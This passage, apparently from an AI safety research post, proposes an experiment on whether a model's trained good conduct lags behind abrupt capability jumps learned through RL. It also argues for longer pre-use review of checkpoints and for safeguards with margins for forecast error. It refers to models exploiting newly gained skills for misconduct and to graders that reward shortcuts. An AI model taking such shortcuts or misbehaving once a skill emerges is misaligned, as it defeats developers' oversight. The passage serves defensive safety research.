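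Researchers could test directly whether good conduct falls behind by first training it into a model and then using RL to teach the model a skill that arrives abruptly, such as solving the factory puzzles. They would test its conduct at checkpoints before, during and after the jump, especially in situations where the new skill makes misconduct possible. Comparing a grader that rewards shortcuts with one that detects them would show whether the model's behaviour changed because of the jump itself or the reward that followed. Until such results exist for capable models, the premise is a serious possibility with some supporting evidence, and a developer would be unwise to assume either that it is true of every model or that it is false.

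### Acting without a forecast

A developer who cannot predict when a jump will come can still limit how long safeguards are too weak. Testing a new checkpoint thoroughly before staff use it widely eliminates most of that time. Anthropic's 24-hour review was a partial version of this, and its August report describes a review process for models before internal use. A longer review would leave time to collect samples large enough to reveal rare successes, and for people to check them.

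Safeguards can also include a margin for forecast error. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution, safeguards adequate for a capability two standard errors above the forecast would be too weak for about one model in 44. Skills that appear abruptly make large errors more common than this, so the margin should reflect the range of possible outcomes, not just the average. If some training runs succeed at a dangerous task and others fail, safeguards designed for the average would be too weak for every run that succeeds. Safeguards designed for success would be stronger than the other runs need, but the developer would learn which kind of run it had only after training.
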